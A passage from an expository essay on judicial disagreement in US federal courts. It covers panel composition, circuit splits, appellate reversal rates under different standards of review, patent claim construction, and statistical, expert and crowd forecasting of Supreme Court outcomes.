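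Most cases don't go to such extreme panels, so 27 per cent overstates the minimum for an ordinary litigant. In a large circuit with equal numbers of appointees from each party, one panel in eight would be all-Republican, three in eight would have one Democrat, three in eight would have two, and one in eight would be all-Democratic. Imagine drawing two panels independently for the same case. The minimum chance that the second would reach a different result is the gap between each pair of panel types, weighted by how often that pair comes up:

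Σ 2*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| = 9 per cent,

where *w* is the share of panels of each type, *r* is its rate of liberal rulings, and the sum counts each pair once. So in at least one contested case in eleven, redrawing the panel would change who wins.

Those rates give every area of law equal weight, so 55 campaign finance cases count as much as 1,176 criminal appeals. Weighting each area by its number of cases reduces the gap between one-party panels from 27 to about 23 percentage points and the minimum for a redraw from 9 to about 8 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between circuits, which would make the minimum too high. But the calculation also ignores disagreement between judges of the same party, which can lead two panels with the same political make-up to different results. For the early 1980s, when both kinds of one-party panel reached liberal results about 45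 per cent of the time, the minimum is zero.

The share of all appeals whose outcome depends on which panel is drawn is determined mostly by the ordinary cases. If contested cases like these made up a tenth of all appeals, and a different panel would change the outcome in 8 per cent of them, they would contribute 0.8 percentage points to that share. If a different panel would change the outcome in only 2 per cent of the other nine tenths, those would contribute 1.8 points, more than twice as much.

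## Conflicting rulings among the US courts of appeals

Which three judges are drawn to hear an appeal can affect many more people than the parties. In every federal court of appeals, the first published decision on a question of federal law binds all later panels in the same circuit. Judges in other circuits may find that decision persuasive but are free to reject it. When they do, the result is a *circuit split*, and the same federal law has different effects in different parts of the country. *Twelve Sisters* (Shauku, 2018) quotes examples collected in 1984. In one, the Tenth Circuit let companies deduct the legal costs of a liquidation from their taxable income, but the Sixth Circuit did not.

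### How a split ends

The Supreme Court can end a split by deciding the question, because all the courts of appeals must then follow its answer. Congress can also end one by passing a clearer statute. A circuit can abandon its own precedent, usually by rehearing a case en banc, and the split disappears if every circuit on one side does this.

Congress rarely steps in to resolve these splits. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) cites a study that found 65 occasions between 1990 and 1998 when Congress passed a law to overrule or confirm a court of appeals decision. The Supreme Court therefore probably has to resolve most of the splits that end, and it decides fewer than a hundred argued cases a year.

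### A newspaper statute, 1976 to 2026

The Newspaper Preservation Act gives struggling newspapers a limited exemption from antitrust law. Two competing papers may enter into a "joint operating arrangement" if the Attorney General consents in writing beforehand. The courts have disagreed about what Section 4(b) of the Act means for papers that go ahead without consent. The Department of Justice took it to mean that they merely fail to qualify for the exemption. On the other reading, the arrangement itself is unlawful.

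The D.C. Circuit upheld the department's position in 1976, and the Sixth Circuit did so in 1991. A comparison of the two circuits at that point would have shown agreement. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit decided *L.V. Sun v. Adelson*, a dispute between two newspaper owners whose arrangement lacked approval. The trial court had accepted the department's reading, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it, held that the plain language of the statute required approval, and ruled the arrangement unenforceable.

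On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left all three rulings standing. In Nevada an unapproved arrangement is now unenforceable, while in Washington, DC, the same arrangement would only lack the exemption. The Ninth Circuit thought the text was plain, though two other courts had upheld the opposite reading.

### How many splits there are, and how long they last

Congress set up committees in the 1970s and again in the 1990s to study how common circuit splits were and whether the country could tolerate them. The legal scholar Arthur Hellman later used a sample of petitions to the Supreme Court to estimate how many splits were unresolved in the late 1980s. But Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, wrote that nobody knew how many splits there were or how long they lasted.

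Beim and Rader collected splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and identified every appeal involved in each. The Supreme Court resolved a third of the splits, usually within three years of the first conflict. It was more likely to act when several circuits were issuing conflicting decisions at about the same time, when judges had dissented, or when the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, asked for review. Unresolved splits continued to produce litigation, but they did not become more likely to be resolved as they aged or as more cases accumulated.

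The Congressional Research Service publishes an annual list of splits among the courts of appeals. Its staff read all the courts' published decisions and pick out those on subjects of interest to Congress in which the court acknowledged that it was disagreeing with another circuit. The service listed 97 splits that arose or widened in 2023. *The United States Courts of Appeals* lists 84 for 2024, and the July 2026 report lists 97 for 2025, 28 of them on criminal law and procedure. An earlier edition, *The U.S. Courts of Appeals*, listed more than 100 for 2025. The service removes decisions that a court has since overturned, so a few of the conflicts in the earlier edition probably ended or narrowed within months.

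The Supreme Court's docket provides a rough check on these numbers. About half of its cases involve conflicts among lower courts, according to *Which Splits?*, an article in the California Law Review, and the Congressional Research Service mentions estimates of around 70 per cent. The Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, so it resolved perhaps 34 to 48 conflicts a term. If that is a third of the splits that arise, about 100 to 140 new ones arise each year.

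This figure is close to the annual lists partly by luck. The lists include old splits that another circuit has joined, and they leave out subjects that don't interest Congress. The Court's docket also includes conflicts involving state courts. Even if only 100 new splits arise each year and two thirds are never resolved, more than 600 accumulate in a decade. The number of splits in force at any time is therefore much larger than an annual count.

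Defenders of the system argue that splits are useful because a question can "percolate" while different judges try out different answers. Shauku tested this on 151 splits that were active between 1998 and 2010 in search and seizure, employment discrimination, securities and labour law, looking at whether the way they ended showed that courts had learned from the conflict. Shauku found little sign of this and concluded that percolation looked more like an after-the-fact justification for a system in need of reform. The test is indirect, since judges can learn a good deal from an opposing opinion and still reject it.

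### Questions that a circuit has not decided before

A list of splits leaves out the questions on which circuits agreed, so it can't show how often they disagree. Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*, includes both agreements and splits. He searched the published opinions of 1993 to 2021 for the phrase "first impression" to find *questions of first impression*, which a circuit has not decided before. He kept those on search and seizure, criminal law and freedom of speech, then followed the citations to find each circuit's first ruling on the same question.

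This produced 239 questions and 1,326 rulings. On 83 of the questions, or 35 per cent, at least one circuit ruled in the liberal direction (for the defendant or the speaker) and at least one in the conservative direction. The rate was about the same for the 171 questions last ruled on in 2015 or earlier, so including the recent questions, on which circuits have had less time to disagree, does not change it much.

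The second appeals court to decide a question contradicted the first about one time in five. This is the best estimate in these data of how often whole courts disagree. It is probably lower than the rate for courts deciding independently, because the second court could read the first court's opinion.

After several circuits had agreed on a question, the next one seldom disagreed. By the seventh court, the chance of a first disagreement was below 5 per cent. Later courts may have followed earlier ones, but the same decline would appear if every court ignored the others, because courts would split early on the difficult questions, and the questions on which they still agreed would be mostly easy ones.

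Another of Taboni's tests avoids this problem. On questions where exactly one circuit disagreed with the rest, the lone ruling tended to come early in the sequence. If the courts had decided independently, it would have been equally likely to come at any point, however easy or hard the question was. The pattern therefore suggests that later courts took account of earlier rulings. Shauku's finding is compatible with this, because courts may be influenced by the first few rulings on a question even if they learn little from an established split.

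Agreement among six circuits is good evidence that the law points to their answer if each reached it independently, but weaker evidence if five of them mainly followed the first.

Taboni also examined the role of ideology. Suppose the police point a thermal camera at a house, and a court must decide whether the search was so intrusive that it should exclude the evidence. A conservative court tolerates more intrusion than a liberal one. If a conservative court excludes the evidence, a more liberal court can infer that it should too. If a liberal court excludes it, a conservative court learns much less, because the search may be too intrusive for the liberal court but not for the conservative one.

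Ideological distance between courts should therefore produce more disagreement when the first court ruled as its politics would suggest, and may produce less when it ruled the other way. Taboni found no apparent effect of distance when he pooled all the rulings, but when he separated the two kinds he found both patterns, which had cancelled out in the pooled data. At the distance between an average liberal panel and an average conservative one, the probability of disagreement differed by about 10 percentage points depending on whether the first court had ruled with or against its leanings.

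These results come from three contested fields, and the 35 per cent could be lower in, for example, bankruptcy law. On the other hand, Taboni compares only which side won on the question, so two circuits that adopted different legal tests but both ruled for the government would count as agreeing.

### Splits compared with appeals

In the 2025 fiscal year the twelve regional circuits decided 24,318 appeals on the merits and published 3,420 precedential opinions. The 97 listed splits amount to 0.4 per cent of the appeals and 2.8 per cent of the published opinions. (The match is slightly loose, because the list follows the calendar year and includes the Federal Circuit, a thirteenth court that hears patent and other specialised appeals.)

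These percentages divide questions by cases, so they do not show that federal law is almost uniform. Most appeals apply settled precedent and give the court no occasion to create a split. The former law clerks whom Taboni interviewed said that cases without any applicable precedent were uncommon, and usually followed a new statute, a recent Supreme Court decision or unfamiliar facts. Among the open questions in his three fields, the rate of conflict was almost ninety times the 0.4 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the higher one covers only new questions that several circuits had to answer, not the courts' whole workload.

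A single split can also affect thousands of people or hardly anyone. If two circuits define a crime differently, the difference affects every prosecution for that crime in both, including those that end in a guilty plea. Later panels follow their circuit's precedent, so their decisions add nothing to the count of splits, even where the split determines who wins. In contrast, the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2025 that a plaintiff must prove that the suit is in the right court district, disagreeing with a 1982 Third Circuit decision that places the burden on the defendant. This split matters mainly when the evidence about the location is missing or evenly balanced.

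The list also has errors in both directions, as the Congressional Research Service acknowledges. It misses conflicts that the court's main opinion doesn't mention, including those that only a dissenting judge points out, and it leaves out unpublished decisions. But some conflicts that courts announce may be too shallow to change how the law applies. Lawyers who want Supreme Court review have a reason to exaggerate conflicts, and *The art of the circuit split* (Dallas, 2026) describes how good advocates use the language of splits to make a petition attractive.

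A single entry on the list can also cover more than two answers. In 2025 the Sixth Circuit considered when a federal judge may decline to hear a lawsuit that asks for both damages and a declaration of the parties' rights. The Sixth Circuit counted four different approaches among nine circuits, and the list records this disagreement as one split.

Computer analysis of every opinion might eventually find the conflicts that judges don't mention. In *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026) used a language model to code about 440,000 published opinions of the courts of appeals from 1892 to 2025, for about $3,000 in about a week. Their database includes the type of litigant, the subject and whether the result was liberal or conservative. To find splits, a program would also have to recognise when two opinions answer the same legal question.

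Accuracy is a further obstacle. The model matched human coders on the direction of the result about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a program flagged a split whenever two opinions on the same question had opposite codes. If each code were right 80 per cent of the time and the mistakes were independent, the program would wrongly flag 32 per cent of the pairs that really agree (1 − 0.8² − 0.2²). The actual share may be lower, because some of the mismatches with human coders are surely the humans' mistakes.

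### What a split adds to a dissent

In a circuit split, each answer has won a majority of a panel after full argument and is law in its circuit, whereas a dissent records one judge's disagreement and has no legal force. The later court has usually read the earlier opinion and explained why it disagrees, so neither answer is easy to dismiss as an oversight.

Circuit splits may also reveal disagreement that dissent rates hide. A judge who doesn't dissent for fear of annoying the two other judges on a panel has less reason to defer to a court in another circuit. Some judges are reluctant to create a split, but Taboni notes that not all are.

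A circuit's position can still depend on the luck of the draw, however. Imagine two large circuits in which 60 per cent of the judges favour reading A of a statute and 40 per cent favour reading B. If judges vote independently, a random panel adopts A with probability

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648.

The two circuits will then adopt opposite readings with probability 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or about 46 per cent, although their judges hold the same mix of views. Each reading then binds every later panel in its circuit. Such a split would show that individual judges disagree about the text, but not that the judges of one circuit differ as a group from those of the other. A conflict between two en banc decisions is better evidence that the courts themselves differ, because each decision has the support of a majority of the judges sitting for the full court.

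## Affirmance and reversal rates on appeal

Appeals allow a more direct comparison of judges than circuit splits, which need two courts and usually two cases, because in an appeal a trial judge and then a panel decide the same case. The federal judiciary's counts show that panels reverse the trial judge in fewer than one appeal in ten. But appeal courts often uphold decisions that their own judges would not have made, so the low reversal rate doesn't by itself show that the law is clear enough for most judges to reach the same answer.

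### The official figures

According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's official website, the twelve regional courts of appeals reversed 7.9 per cent of the appeals they decided on the merits in the year to 30 September 2025. The last column of the table gives a rate calculated from the same counts, but only for appeals in which the panel affirmed the decision, reversed it or sent the case back (*remanded* it). Remands count as reversals.

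| Type of case | Decided on the merits | Official reversal rate | Reversed or remanded, as recalculated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal | 6,962 | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Prisoners' petitions, US government a party | 1,444 | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| Prisoners' petitions, other | 3,237 | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Other civil, US government a party | 1,363 | 11.4% | 14.4% |
| Other civil, private parties | 5,602 | 11.5% | 13.9% |
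| Bankruptcy | 648 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Government agencies | 2,454 | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| All of these | 21,710 | 7.9% | 11.8% |

Prisoners seem to do badly in the official figures mainly because many of them need a judge's permission, called a certificate of appealability, to appeal. Judges refused it in nearly half of the 3,237 petitions in the third row, and the official rate counts each refusal as a decision that stood. Among the appeals that panels affirmed, reversed or remanded, prisoners did about as well as other civil litigants.

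The official count also treats an appeal as affirmed if the panel affirmed part of the decision and reversed the rest. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals and is not in the table, has published partial affirmances separately. Its *Appeals Terminated on the Merits* for 2007 shows that it reversed 53 of 315 appeals in private civil cases (17 per cent) and affirmed another 57 only in part. It therefore disagreed with at least some of the decision in 35 per cent of the 315 appeals.

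A few unusual batches of cases can also distort the rates. The D.C. Circuit reversed 153 of its 176 criminal appeals, while the other eleven circuits reversed 5.4 per cent of theirs. U.S. Courts gives no reason, but the likely one is President Trump's pardon in January 2025 of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol, which would have led the court to set aside convictions still under appeal. In bankruptcy, the distortion lowers the reversal rate. The Second Circuit reversed 1 of 417 appeals, perhaps because many of them came from the same bankruptcy, while the other circuits reversed 27 of 231, or 12 per cent.

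*Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities* (Stanzione 2016) reported a national reversal rate of 8.6 per cent in 2015, so the rate has changed little in ten years. Over the same period the Seventh Circuit's rate fell from 18.3 per cent, then the highest in the country, to 8.2 per cent. That fall surely has some explanation other than federal law becoming twice as clear there.

### The same disagreement under different standards of review

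The *standard of review* is the degree of deference an appeal court owes to the decision below, and it depends on the kind of question. Under *de novo* review, which applies to questions of law, the panel decides the question afresh, without deference to the trial judge. Under *clear error* review, the panel must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless it is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake. Under *substantial evidence* review, a government agency's factual findings stand if a reasonable person could have reached them on the same record. *Abuse of discretion* review applies to choices that the law leaves largely to the trial judge, such as the length of a sentence, and the panel intervenes only if the choice was unreasonable or rested on a legal mistake.

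Suppose a court of appeals reviews 1,000 decisions, and its judges would themselves have decided 300 of them differently. Of those 300, they think 200 were wrong on a close question, 70 were clearly wrong, and 30 were decisions no reasonable judge could have made.

| The panel's opinion of the decision | Decisions | De novo | Clear error | Abuse of discretion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 700 | stands | stands | stands |
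| Wrong, but close | 200 | reversed | stands | stands |
| Clearly wrong | 70 | reversed | reversed | stands |
| Unreasonable | 30 | reversed | reversed | reversed |
| Reversal rate | | 30% | 10% | 3% |

The panel disagrees with the trial judge in 30 per cent of cases each time, yet the affirmance rate is 70, 90 or 97 per cent, depending on the standard of review. Review for substantial evidence would probably give a rate between 90 and 97 per cent. Real appeals raise different questions under different standards, sometimes several in one case, and the official rates combine them.

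### Patent claims and review without deference

Patent law is a good place to look for the disagreement that deference usually hides, because for years the Federal Circuit reviewed *claim construction* de novo. A patent ends with one or more *claims*, each a single sentence that defines what the owner can stop others from making or doing. Claim construction is the interpretation of these claims, and it often decides who wins.

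Herbert Markman held a patent on a system for tracking "inventory" in dry-cleaning shops, and sued Westview Instruments. According to Schwartz (2010), in *Pre-Markman Reversal Rates*, Markman argued that "inventory" covered transaction totals in dollars, while Westview argued that it meant articles of clothing. The jury sided with Markman, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. In 1996 the Supreme Court held in his case that judges, not juries, must interpret patent claims, and in *Cybor* (1998) the Federal Circuit confirmed that it would review judges' interpretations de novo.

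Kimberly Moore, then a law professor and now a Federal Circuit judge, counted the results of every Federal Circuit appeal on claim construction from the 1996 ruling to the end of 2003. In *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008), Schwartz independently repeated the count and extended it to June 2007.

| | Moore, 1996–2003 | Schwartz, 1996–2003 | Schwartz, 1996–2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terms that the trial court "wrongly" construed | 34.5% | 33.9% | 32.5% |
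| Cases with at least one such term | 37.5% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| Judgments overturned for this reason | 29.7% | 29.3% | 29.7% |

"Wrongly" here means only that the Federal Circuit disagreed. In about a fifth of the cases where it disagreed, it still upheld the judgment because the disputed term did not affect the outcome. The reversal rate is about twice the 13.9 per cent for private civil appeals in 2025, but the two rates come from different years and courts, and trial judges rarely have any training in the technologies involved.

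The result also depends on which appeals a researcher counts. Christian Chu found that the Federal Circuit changed the trial court's interpretation in 44 per cent of 179 appeals between 1998 and early 2000. Chu left out appeals that the court affirmed without an opinion, and counting those agreements would have lowered the rate.

Trial judges disagree with the Federal Circuit on about a third of claim terms, whereas a judge who chose between two proposed readings by tossing a coin would disagree on about half. The trial judge Marsha Pechman therefore overstated the problem when she said that, with so many reversals, "you might as well throw darts". But Schwartz found that trial judges got no better at claim construction after their earlier rulings had been appealed. He suggested that the task may be indeterminate, that trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn it, or that the Federal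 Circuit may teach it badly in its opinions. Moore had offered a simpler reason to expect little improvement, that interpreting the terms of one patent doesn't make it easier to interpret those of another. If so, trial judges' failure to improve is weak evidence about whether a given claim has one correct meaning.

The Federal Circuit's reversal rate on the interpretation of patent claims peaked above 40 per cent, according to Anderson and Menell's *Informal Deference* (2013). An earlier version, *From de novo Review to Informal Deference* (2012), covers all the court's decisions on claim interpretation from 2000 to 2011. The rate fell sharply just after *Phillips* (2005) and stayed well below its earlier level. In *Phillips*, the full court told judges to rely mainly on the patent itself and its history at the patent office, and to give dictionaries less weight. Anderson and Menell think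 it more plausible that the Federal Circuit had begun to defer to trial judges, although its official standard was still de novo review, than that clearer instructions had brought the two levels of court closer together. If they are right, trial and appellate judges may have disagreed about the meaning of patents as often as before, but the appellate panels reversed less.

The Supreme Court made deference partly official in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), holding that the Federal Circuit must accept a trial judge's factual findings based on expert testimony or other evidence from outside the patent unless they are clearly wrong. The panel still decides de novo what the claim means. *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, puts the affirmance rate for appeals from trial courts at around two-thirds since 2020, but this rate covers every issue in those appeals,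 so it can't show what *Teva* changed.

### Sentencing under changing standards

In criminal sentencing, the standard of review has changed several times, while the trial judge's task has stayed broadly the same. From 1996, appeal courts reviewed departures from the federal guidelines for abuse of discretion, according to *Empirical Questions and Evidence in Rita* (2007). In 2003 Congress required them to review departures de novo. One trial judge, Edward Harrington, withdrew from a case rather than impose a sentence the appeal court had prescribed. He complained that the new law made the trial judge "superfluous", even one who had presided over two complex jury trials in the case, according to *Review of Sentencing Departures* (Goldstein, 2004).

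The 2005 ruling that made the guidelines advisory also replaced de novo review with a test of whether the sentence was reasonable. *Gall v. United States* (2007) showed how lenient that test was. As a student, Brian Gall had joined a conspiracy to sell ecstasy, then left it and rebuilt his life. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the trial judge gave him 36 months' probation. The appeal court reversed the sentence, and the Supreme Court reinstated it. The justices held that appeal courts must review every sentence for abuse of discretion and can't reverse one merely because they might reasonably have chosen another. Appeal judges may therefore affirm a sentence they openly disagree with.

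The 1974 experiment, in which fifty judges sentenced the same offenders, suggests how much disagreement can go undetected under a lenient standard of review. *Do Standards of Review Matter?* (Fischman and Schanzenbach 2011) tested whether the standard also affects what trial judges do. Democratic appointees gave more lenient sentences than Republican appointees, and the gap widened significantly when review was deferential. Fischman and Schanzenbach conclude that the prospect of reversal constrains judges. But the 2005 ruling freed judges from the guidelines as well as from strict review, and their freedom from the guidelines could explain some of the widening. Judges appointed before the guidelines existed departed from them more often, and the standard of review did not significantly affect this. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that the threat of reversal constrains judges more when they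 respect the rules they are applying.

Strict review can therefore lead to few reversals if trial judges anticipate what the appeal court wants. The legal scholars Bibas and Schanzenbach argue that, under the sentencing guidelines, the threat of reversal disciplines judges before they sentence, and reversal corrects sentences afterwards. Lenient review can also lead to few reversals, because panels uphold sentences they dislike. Nancy Gertner, a former federal trial judge, argues in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review* (2021) that review has become too lenient, and that appeal courts have largely given up their role of criticising the guidelines and guiding judges who depart from them. So a low reversal rate for sentences could mean that judges agree closely or hardly at all.

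Critics and appeal courts also dispute whether this disagreement matters. According to *Appellate Review of Sentences*, critics object that deference lets each sentencing judge make his or her own law. Appeal courts reply that trial judges know the details of the case and so choose better sentences. Both can be right, since two judges can each tailor a sentence carefully to the same offender and still choose terms years apart.

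### Workload, habit and the decision to appeal

Judges on the courts of appeals are busy, and a judge short of time may find it easier to affirm, since a reversal normally requires explaining what the trial judge got wrong. The average active judge took part in 354 decisions on the merits in the year to June 2025, down from 433 five years earlier, according to the national caseload profile in U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals*. In the year to September 2025 the courts decided 76 per cent of such cases without oral argument (U.S. Courts).

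In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), Bert Huang tested whether heavier caseloads affect reversal rates. Immigration appeals surged in the early 2000s, and most of the extra cases went to the Second and Ninth Circuits. Huang found that these two courts then became less likely to reverse trial judges in ordinary civil cases. The design is persuasive because the extra work came from outside the civil cases whose outcomes changed.

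A simple comparison of workloads and reversal rates between circuits is less informative. In U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*, active judges on the Eighth Circuit took part in 535 merits decisions each and those on the Tenth in 222, yet both circuits reversed 5.6 per cent of appeals. The First Circuit, with 267 decisions per judge, reversed 14.4 per cent.

Appeal judges may also affirm because, like other people, they prefer to leave things as they are and feel less responsible for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they cause. Chris Guthrie and Tracey George suggested this in *The Futility of Appeal* (2005) as one explanation for what they called the "affirmance effect". On this account, a judge would feel worse about making a new mistake by reversing a good decision than about leaving another judge's mistake in place.

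Reversal rates depend partly on which decisions the losing parties choose to appeal. Many appeals are weak, partly because convicted defendants often pay nothing for them, so panels reverse less often than they would if losers appealed only when they had a good chance. The Supreme Court chooses its own cases, and it has reversed 71.4 per cent of the decisions it has reviewed since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*.

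Patent litigants have reasons to appeal even when they doubt they will win. Schwartz points out that an appeal is cheap compared with the sums at stake, and that de novo review and a well-known reversal rate encourage the loser to try. But some hard cases never reach the appeal court. Schwartz quotes Richard Posner as saying that trial judges can press the parties in a really tough case to settle, so that there is nothing to appeal. A judge who did this regularly would have a good affirmance record, but the statistics would omit the cases where other judges were most likely to disagree.

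### How far a reversal rate bounds disagreement

Let *D* be the share of reviewed decisions that the panel would have decided differently, and *s* the share of those disagreements strong enough for the panel to reverse. The reversal rate is then

*R* = *D* × *s*.

Since *s* can't exceed 1, panels disagree with trial judges at least as often as they reverse them. In the invented court, *s* was one third under clear-error review. If it were also one third across the real courts of appeals, the official reversal rate of 7.9 per cent would mean that panels disagreed with about 24 per cent of the decisions they reviewed. Nobody has measured *s*, so the true rate of disagreement could be 10 per cent or 50 per cent. An affirmance rate of 92 per cent therefore implies that panels disagree with at least 8 per cent or so of decisions, but it doesn't provide a useful maximum.

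The reversal rate is an imperfect minimum for how often judges disagree. Panels sometimes reverse without disagreeing, as when a pardon or a new Supreme Court ruling overtakes a decision that was right when the judge made it. The rate also covers only decisions that someone appealed, which may be more contestable than the rest. Deference makes the law look clearer than it is, while the selection of disputes can make it look less clear, and we can't tell from the reversal rate alone which effect is larger. Deference affects the patent figures less, at least in the years before *Phillips*. Those figures are good evidence that competent judges disagreed about the meaning of roughly a third of the contested terms that reached the Federal Circuit.

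A reversal does not prove that the trial judge erred. Ronald Nystrom had a patent on a curved "board" for building decks, and sued Trex, which made its boards from a composite of wood and plastic. The trial judge held that a "board" had to be wood cut from a log. In 2004 the Federal Circuit held that this reading was too narrow. After *Phillips* it reheard the case and in 2005 agreed with the trial judge. The patent, the evidence and the trial judge's ruling were the same both times. Schwartz also cites Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge, who found that the result of a claim construction appeal depended partly on which Federal Circuit judges heard it.

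Suppose every question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, and that trial judges find it 80 per cent of the time and panels 90 per cent, with independent mistakes. Under de novo review, the panel will reverse in 26 cases out of 100. It will correct an error in 18 of them and replace a right answer with a wrong one in the other 8, so almost a third of the reversals are mistakes even though the panel is more accurate than the trial judge. Where the law permits both answers, a de novo reversal corrects no error. A reversal for abuse of discretion is better evidence of error, because the panel must think the decision was unreasonable and not merely different from its own.

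## Forecasting court decisions

Reversal rates also set the baseline for predicting a court's decisions. The US Supreme Court reverses most of the rulings it reviews, so a forecaster there has to do better than always predicting "reverse". Forecasts have come from statisticians, law professors, players of an online game and language models.

### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

Two political scientists and two law professors tried to predict the outcome of every case the U.S. Supreme Court would hear in its October 2002 term. They used a statistical model and a group of legal experts, and posted both sets of forecasts online before oral argument in each case. Martin, Quinn and colleagues explain both methods in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*.

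The model had learned from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used only six features of a case:

- the circuit it came from
- the area of law
- the type of party asking for review (the *petitioner*), such as an employer or the federal government
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

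The researchers chose these features because they were available in advance and plausibly related to the outcome. None of them records what a statute or precedent says.

The model consisted of eleven *classification trees*, each a sequence of simple questions that leads to a forecast. The first tree predicted whether the decision would be unanimously liberal, and the second whether it would be unanimously conservative. If only one of them predicted unanimity, that was the forecast. If both or neither did, the other nine trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes gave the outcome.

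The first test in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree predicted that she would vote to reverse. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, an appeals court had upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, which counted as a liberal ruling, so the tree predicted a vote to reverse. O'Connor voted to uphold the policy. *Gratz v. Bollinger*, a case about undergraduate admissions, had the same six features, so the model could not distinguish it from *Grutter* and made the same forecast, which was correct.

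Of the 83 experts, 71 were academics and 12 were appellate lawyers, and 38 had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each predicted the outcomes of one or more cases in their own field, without discussing them with the other experts. They could use any information they liked.

| | Statistical model | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcomes predicted correctly | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) |
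| Justices' votes predicted correctly | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The experts are more accurate if the majority view among those assigned to each case is treated as their joint forecast. There was a majority in 61 cases, and it was right in 40 of them (65.6 per cent). In the other seven cases there were only two experts, and they disagreed. The model's lead over these joint forecasts is not statistically significant.

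The experts could do slightly better on votes and much worse on outcomes because one misjudged vote can change the predicted outcome of a close case. Suppose the Court reverses five to four. A forecaster who misjudges one justice in the majority gets eight votes right and the outcome wrong, while one who predicts a unanimous reversal gets the outcome right with only five correct votes. In 2002 the experts were least accurate on O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case, and most accurate on the most liberal and most conservative justices. More than two thirds of their survey responses rated the justices' policy preferences as important to the forecast.

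The model in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) did particularly well in economic cases, according to the paper's abstract. The experts did better in the eight cases on judicial power, most of which raised narrow points of procedure. One of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, asked whether a statute that lets a plaintiff sue in either state or federal court stops the defendant from moving a state lawsuit to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously say no and affirm, while the model predicted a five-to-four reversal. According to Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium*, Suzanna Sherry took the experts' success in such cases as evidence that law still plays a crucial part in the Court's decisions.

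Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the New York Times, made predictions in 16 of her reports that term and got 12 right, also 75 per cent. She had the advantage of hearing the oral arguments first, and she could choose which cases to predict.

### A model for two centuries

The 2002 model worked only for one set of nine justices. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model that handles changes in the Court's membership, and tests it on about 28,000 outcomes and 240,000 votes from 1816 to 2015. The model is a *random forest*, which averages the forecasts of many classification trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data. It also uses the justices' records, including how often each has voted to reverse or dissented. For each term, the model is trained only on earlier terms. It adds trees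 before the term begins, and starts again with a new forest when a justice joins or leaves.

The model correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of outcomes and 71.9 per cent of votes. Always predicting reversal would be too weak a baseline over this period, because the Court reversed in only about 40 per cent of the cases, and reversal became the more common outcome only in recent decades. Katz and colleagues therefore compared their model with a rule that predicts whichever result was more common over the previous ten terms. This rule got 67.5 per cent of outcomes and 66.2 per cent of votes right. They chose ten terms with hindsight because that length worked nearly best, which made the rule harder to beat. Over the last century of the data, the model was still nearly 5 per cent more accurate than the rule.

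*Skill* can be calculated in the same way as kappa, with accuracy in place of agreement and the base rate in place of chance:

skill = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate).

Over the two centuries, the model closed 8 per cent of the gap between the simple rule and perfect forecasting for outcomes, or (70.2 − 67.5) / (100 − 67.5), and 17 per cent for votes. Its advantage shrank after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

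The Court reversed 63 per cent of cases over the 35 terms before Katz and colleagues' study, which is a reasonable base rate for the 2002 contest. Measured against that rate, the statistical model had a skill of 32 per cent. The experts, taken individually, had a skill of minus 11 per cent, so they would have done better by predicting a reversal every time. The reversal rate in the 2002 term itself may have been several points higher or lower, which would change both skill figures.

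### The crowd

FantasySCOTUS is a free online contest where anyone can predict the justices' votes and revise the predictions after oral argument. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed the forecasts of more than 7,000 players in 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms. A simple majority of players predicted 66.4 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 64.6 per cent for always predicting reversal. Many players were casual, since the average participant took part in only 1.09 terms.

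The researchers then tried 277,201 ways of giving more weight to players with a good record or more experience. The best got 80.8 per cent of outcomes right, but this exaggerates what the crowd could have achieved at the time, because nobody knew in 2011 which method would turn out best. The average over all the methods is a fairer figure. It beat "always reverse" by 9.5 points, for a score of about 74 per cent and a skill of 27 per cent. All but eight of the methods beat the rule, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of method.

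The FantasySCOTUS crowd correctly predicted 83.05 per cent of cases in the 2023 term but 76.36 per cent in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The 2024 winner scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points, which at ten points a vote means 484 of 495 votes, or 98 per cent. If the score is right, luck can't explain it, and someone who followed the Court closely could foresee some votes that most forecasters got wrong.

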